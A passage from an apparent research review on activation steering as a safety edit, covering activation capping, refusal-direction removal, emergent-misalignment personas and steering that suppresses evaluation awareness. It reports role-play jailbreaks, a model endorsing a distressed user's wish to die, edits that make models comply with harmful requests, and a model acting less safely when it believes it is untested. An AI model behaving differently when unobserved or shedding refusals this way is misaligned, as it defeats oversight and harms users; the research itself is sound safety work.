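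Even if all the damage came from leaving the range of natural activations, the best edit might not stay within it. There might be no natural activation that removes the behaviour, or many that remove it but also change something else. Weakening an edit as a precaution can also make the result less natural. When weekdays are represented on a circle, moving in a straight line from Monday to Thursday ends on a natural activation, but stopping halfway does not.

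### When the nearest safe activation belongs to another question

Suppose the first coordinate in the running example represents the subject of a request. A dangerous request has the activation (3, 1), so its reading is 4, and any reading of 2 or less counts as safe. An editor who wants a natural result replaces the activation with a recorded one that meets this condition. Two are available:

| Recorded activation | Where it came from | Length of the edit | Squared Mahalanobis norm | Σ cost |
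|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.8) | a cooking question | 1.81 | 0.4 | 29.2 |
| (3, −1) | a refusal of the same request | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The cooking activation is closer by length and much closer by the Mahalanobis norm. Choosing it would make the output safe by changing the subject. The Σ cost selects the refusal, but only because the subject varies more than the second coordinate. If the variances were swapped, it would select the cooking activation by a wide margin.

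A more dependable solution is to add the success condition that the subject stays the same, so δ₁ = 0. The only edit left on the line δ₁ + δ₂ = −2 is then (0, −2), whatever the cost matrix. In a real model, applying this condition requires knowing which directions represent the subject.

Alternatively, the editor can take the replacement from a prompt that asks the same question. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* with answers in JSON, a data format. They gave two small Gemma models simple sums, with and without an instruction not to wrap the answer in code markers. Copying the activations at layers 20 to 25 from the run with the instruction into the run without it removed the markers in all ten tests. This is encouraging for natural replacements, but format is easy to separate from content. A disguised dangerous request could be paired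 with the plain version that the model refuses, but the two prompts differ in more than the model's willingness to answer.

### When the unsafe behaviour is natural

A plausibility requirement gives no reason to change an unsafe activation that the model produces on its own. In the running example, the unsafe activation could be (0, 0), the most typical activation, and every edit would then make it less typical.

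*The Assistant Axis* (2026) shows that real models reach harmful states without any edit. For each of three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, the researchers found a direction by subtracting the average activation during role-play from the average when the model acted as its usual assistant character. In conversations with simulated users, activations stayed near the assistant end of this direction during coding and writing, but moved away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The researchers had designed the simulated user to try to draw out worrying answers, so the example does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

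An editor can respond by asking for closeness to *safe* natural activations. Artelt and Hammer's density condition for counterfactuals has this form, since it uses only the density of the desired class. *The Assistant Axis* applies a simpler version called activation capping. If v is the direction, scaled to length one, and τ is a minimum reading, the edit is

δ = (τ − h·v)v when h·v is below τ, and zero otherwise

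This is the shortest edit that raises the reading to τ. Natural activations affect the edit only through τ, which the researchers set at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded responses. That value is roughly the average for the assistant character. The formula doesn't guarantee that the edited activation is typical in other respects.

Capping at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence did not fall. This is among the most relevant evidence for safety edits, because the aim was to remove harmful behaviour and the tests covered several abilities. But the jailbreaks originally succeeded 65% to 88% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the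 best setting using these same tests, which probably makes the tradeoff look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

Distance from the assistant character correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Strictly requiring the model to stay near the assistant would therefore restrict harmless role-play too.

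### When the edit only just works

Capping stops as soon as the reading reaches the threshold, so a small change can push the reading back over it, as with the closest counterfactuals. Suppose that a reading of 2 or less is safe in the running example, and that each new context adds normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. An edit that ends at exactly 2 then fails in half of all contexts. To fail in only 5%, it has to aim for about 1.18. The required change from a reading of 4 grows from −2 to −2.82, and the disruption, which is proportional to ρ², roughly doubles.

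That may be a reasonable trade-off, but a margin helps only if a stronger push has the intended effect. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) describes how steering can do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Where the effect is reversed, a larger edit makes matters worse. Braun studied 36 sets of two-choice questions with Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups were well separated along the steering vector. An operator could check both before using an edit. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary changes in the inputs can also weaken steering.

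A removed behaviour can return even when the edit remains in place. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) removed or weakened the refusal direction in five models by building the edit into their weights. The average refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on general instructions, about 0.1% of which had refusals as answers, and the rate rose to 61%. After a different kind of training, based on a reward model, it was only 7%.

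Fine-tuning reversed less than 1% of the weight edit in every run, so the models must have recovered refusal in some other way. Glass and colleagues suspect that removing the same direction again would not work, though they did not test this. If they are right, a larger margin along that direction would not have prevented refusal from returning. They removed a safe behaviour, refusal, and the training data contained examples of it. An unsafe behaviour might return less readily if later training data contained no examples of it.

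Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, proposes a test for whether an edit has removed an unsafe disposition or only suppressed it. Nadaf edited the weights of Qwen2.5-14B to remove directions linked to a reckless persona, then added the persona back to the activations at increasing strength. If the edit had removed the disposition, restoring it should have required greater strength. But the edited model began to favour misaligned answers at the same strength as the unedited one, and a trigger prompt also restored the preference. The edited weight directions overlapped with the misalignment direction only about as much as expected by chance, so the failure may reflect this edit more than weight edits in general.

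### When the reading changes and the behaviour persists

Galeone and colleagues also studied questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. A linear probe on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B separated these perfectly from questions about real things. Yet adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model invent more answers. Another direction that distinguished the two groups had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that produced refusals.

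Let q be the detecting direction and r the refusing direction, both of length one. The shortest edit that changes the reading along q by ρ is ρq, which changes the reading along r by only 0.12ρ. To change the reading along r by ρ, an edit along r needs length ρ, while an edit along q must be 8.3 times as long, with a squared length 69 times as large. The smallest edit that changes the probe's reading can therefore be a very inefficient way to change the behaviour.

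Galeone and colleagues got better results by turning the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusing one. This edit raised the refusal rate for subtly false questions from 13% to 60% and caused only one false refusal among 55 questions about real things. The angle may not matter much, since all six angles from 0 to 90 degrees gave similar results in a pilot with 20 invented items.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar gap in models' written reasoning. Its probes predicted which of three types of behaviour an example would show. For the type easiest to change, steering along a single direction altered at most 5% of examples, while strong steering along eight directions altered 25% (14 of 57). None of the settings had much effect on another type.

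Nadaf found the same problem with misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning on bad advice in one area had made a model misaligned on unrelated questions. Removing the persona directions while this model generated text eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). A probe that read only those directions at the edited layers would have shown complete success. When Nadaf instead removed the directions throughout fine-tuning, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the edit also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The directions seem to have been necessary for the misalignment to form, but the finished model may have had other ways to express it.

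### Experiments that add a behaviour instead of removing one

Many of the main experiments on closeness had other aims than removing unsafe behaviour.

| Source | Kind of closeness | What the edits did |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Σ cost | made models comply with harmful requests |
| Luo and colleagues | return to natural activations | added concepts, personas and positive sentiment |
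| Wurgaft and colleagues | curve through natural activations | changed weekdays, months, letters and ages |
| *FishBack* | Fisher matrix | changed verb forms |
| Picozzi | Fisher matrix of protected prompts | increased truthfulness or reduced sycophancy |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | least average change | replaced concepts and reduced toxic text |
| *The Assistant Axis* | shortest edit to a typical reading | reduced harmful answers |

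An edit that adds a behaviour may not remove it when its sign is reversed. The edits δ and −δ have the same length, Σ cost and Mahalanobis norm, because (−δ)ᵀM(−δ) = δᵀMδ. But they end at different activations, one of which may be much less natural, and removal starts from an activation where the unsafe behaviour is already present.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tested whether features could both cause and correct misalignment. The features that were best at making Qwen and Gemma 2 misaligned did not reliably correct models that fine-tuning had already misaligned. Other features did much better. For example, strengthening one that fine-tuning had suppressed reduced misaligned answers in a Llama model from 23% to 1.7%. A direction's success at adding a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will also remove that behaviour.

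The experiments with verb forms support using the Fisher matrix to reduce unrelated changes in the next token, and those with weekdays support using curves where the model represents an ordered set. To extend either result to refusal or deception, we would need to compare edits that remove the same amount of unsafe behaviour, then test whether they preserve general abilities and work in new contexts.

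### An operator, a researcher and an evaluator

An operator who wants to suppress a behaviour mainly needs the model to answer other requests as it normally would. The answer to a dangerous request should change a great deal, so there is little reason to keep it close to the original. The edit should therefore change the output as little as possible on ordinary prompts, while suppressing the behaviour by a generous margin on dangerous ones.

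*AlphaSteer* (2025) follows this approach. It learns a matrix that computes an edit from each activation, with almost no edit for benign prompts and an edit towards refusal for malicious ones. Its protection depends on the benign examples used for training. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues warn that the matrix can overfit when data are scarce, because its number of entries grows with the square of the activation's dimension, reaching nearly 17 million for a full matrix at 4,096 dimensions. They report a better tradeoff between toxicity and performance with their own gate, which has far fewer parameters.

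A researcher who wants to explain a behaviour needs the edit to work through the model's usual computation. Activations should look natural at later layers as well as at the edited layer, because an edit that stays close at its own layer may still produce the result through a hidden pathway. It also helps to change only the property under study, for instance by copying an activation from a matched prompt. A large effect on the output is acceptable, and may be what the researcher's explanation predicts.

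An evaluator might ask how a model would behave if it did not treat its situation as a test. Mishra and colleagues describe a test by Anthropic in which Claude 4.5 normally gave almost no unsafe responses. Steering that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated increased unsafe behaviour, with a misalignment rate of 8% in one trial. That rate could reflect how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real, or a side effect of the edit. Comparing the result with the effects of same-sized edits in unrelated directions would help distinguish the two.

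Evaluators also should not assume that users could get the same response by prompting that steering produces. Mishra and colleagues tested a Llama model that had been given extra training to resist attacks on its activations. It complied with none of the harmful requests under a simple text attack, but with 91% under steering. Someone with access to the activations could exploit this weakness, but the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to an ordinary user.

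Minimising the change in a model's output would bias an evaluation. Suppose several edits are equally good at suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested, and the evaluator chooses the one that changes its answers least. If the model behaves worse when it believes nobody is testing it, this rule favours the edit that hides the difference. The evaluator can still use output change on unrelated prompts to check for side effects, but must not penalise changes in the answers under evaluation.
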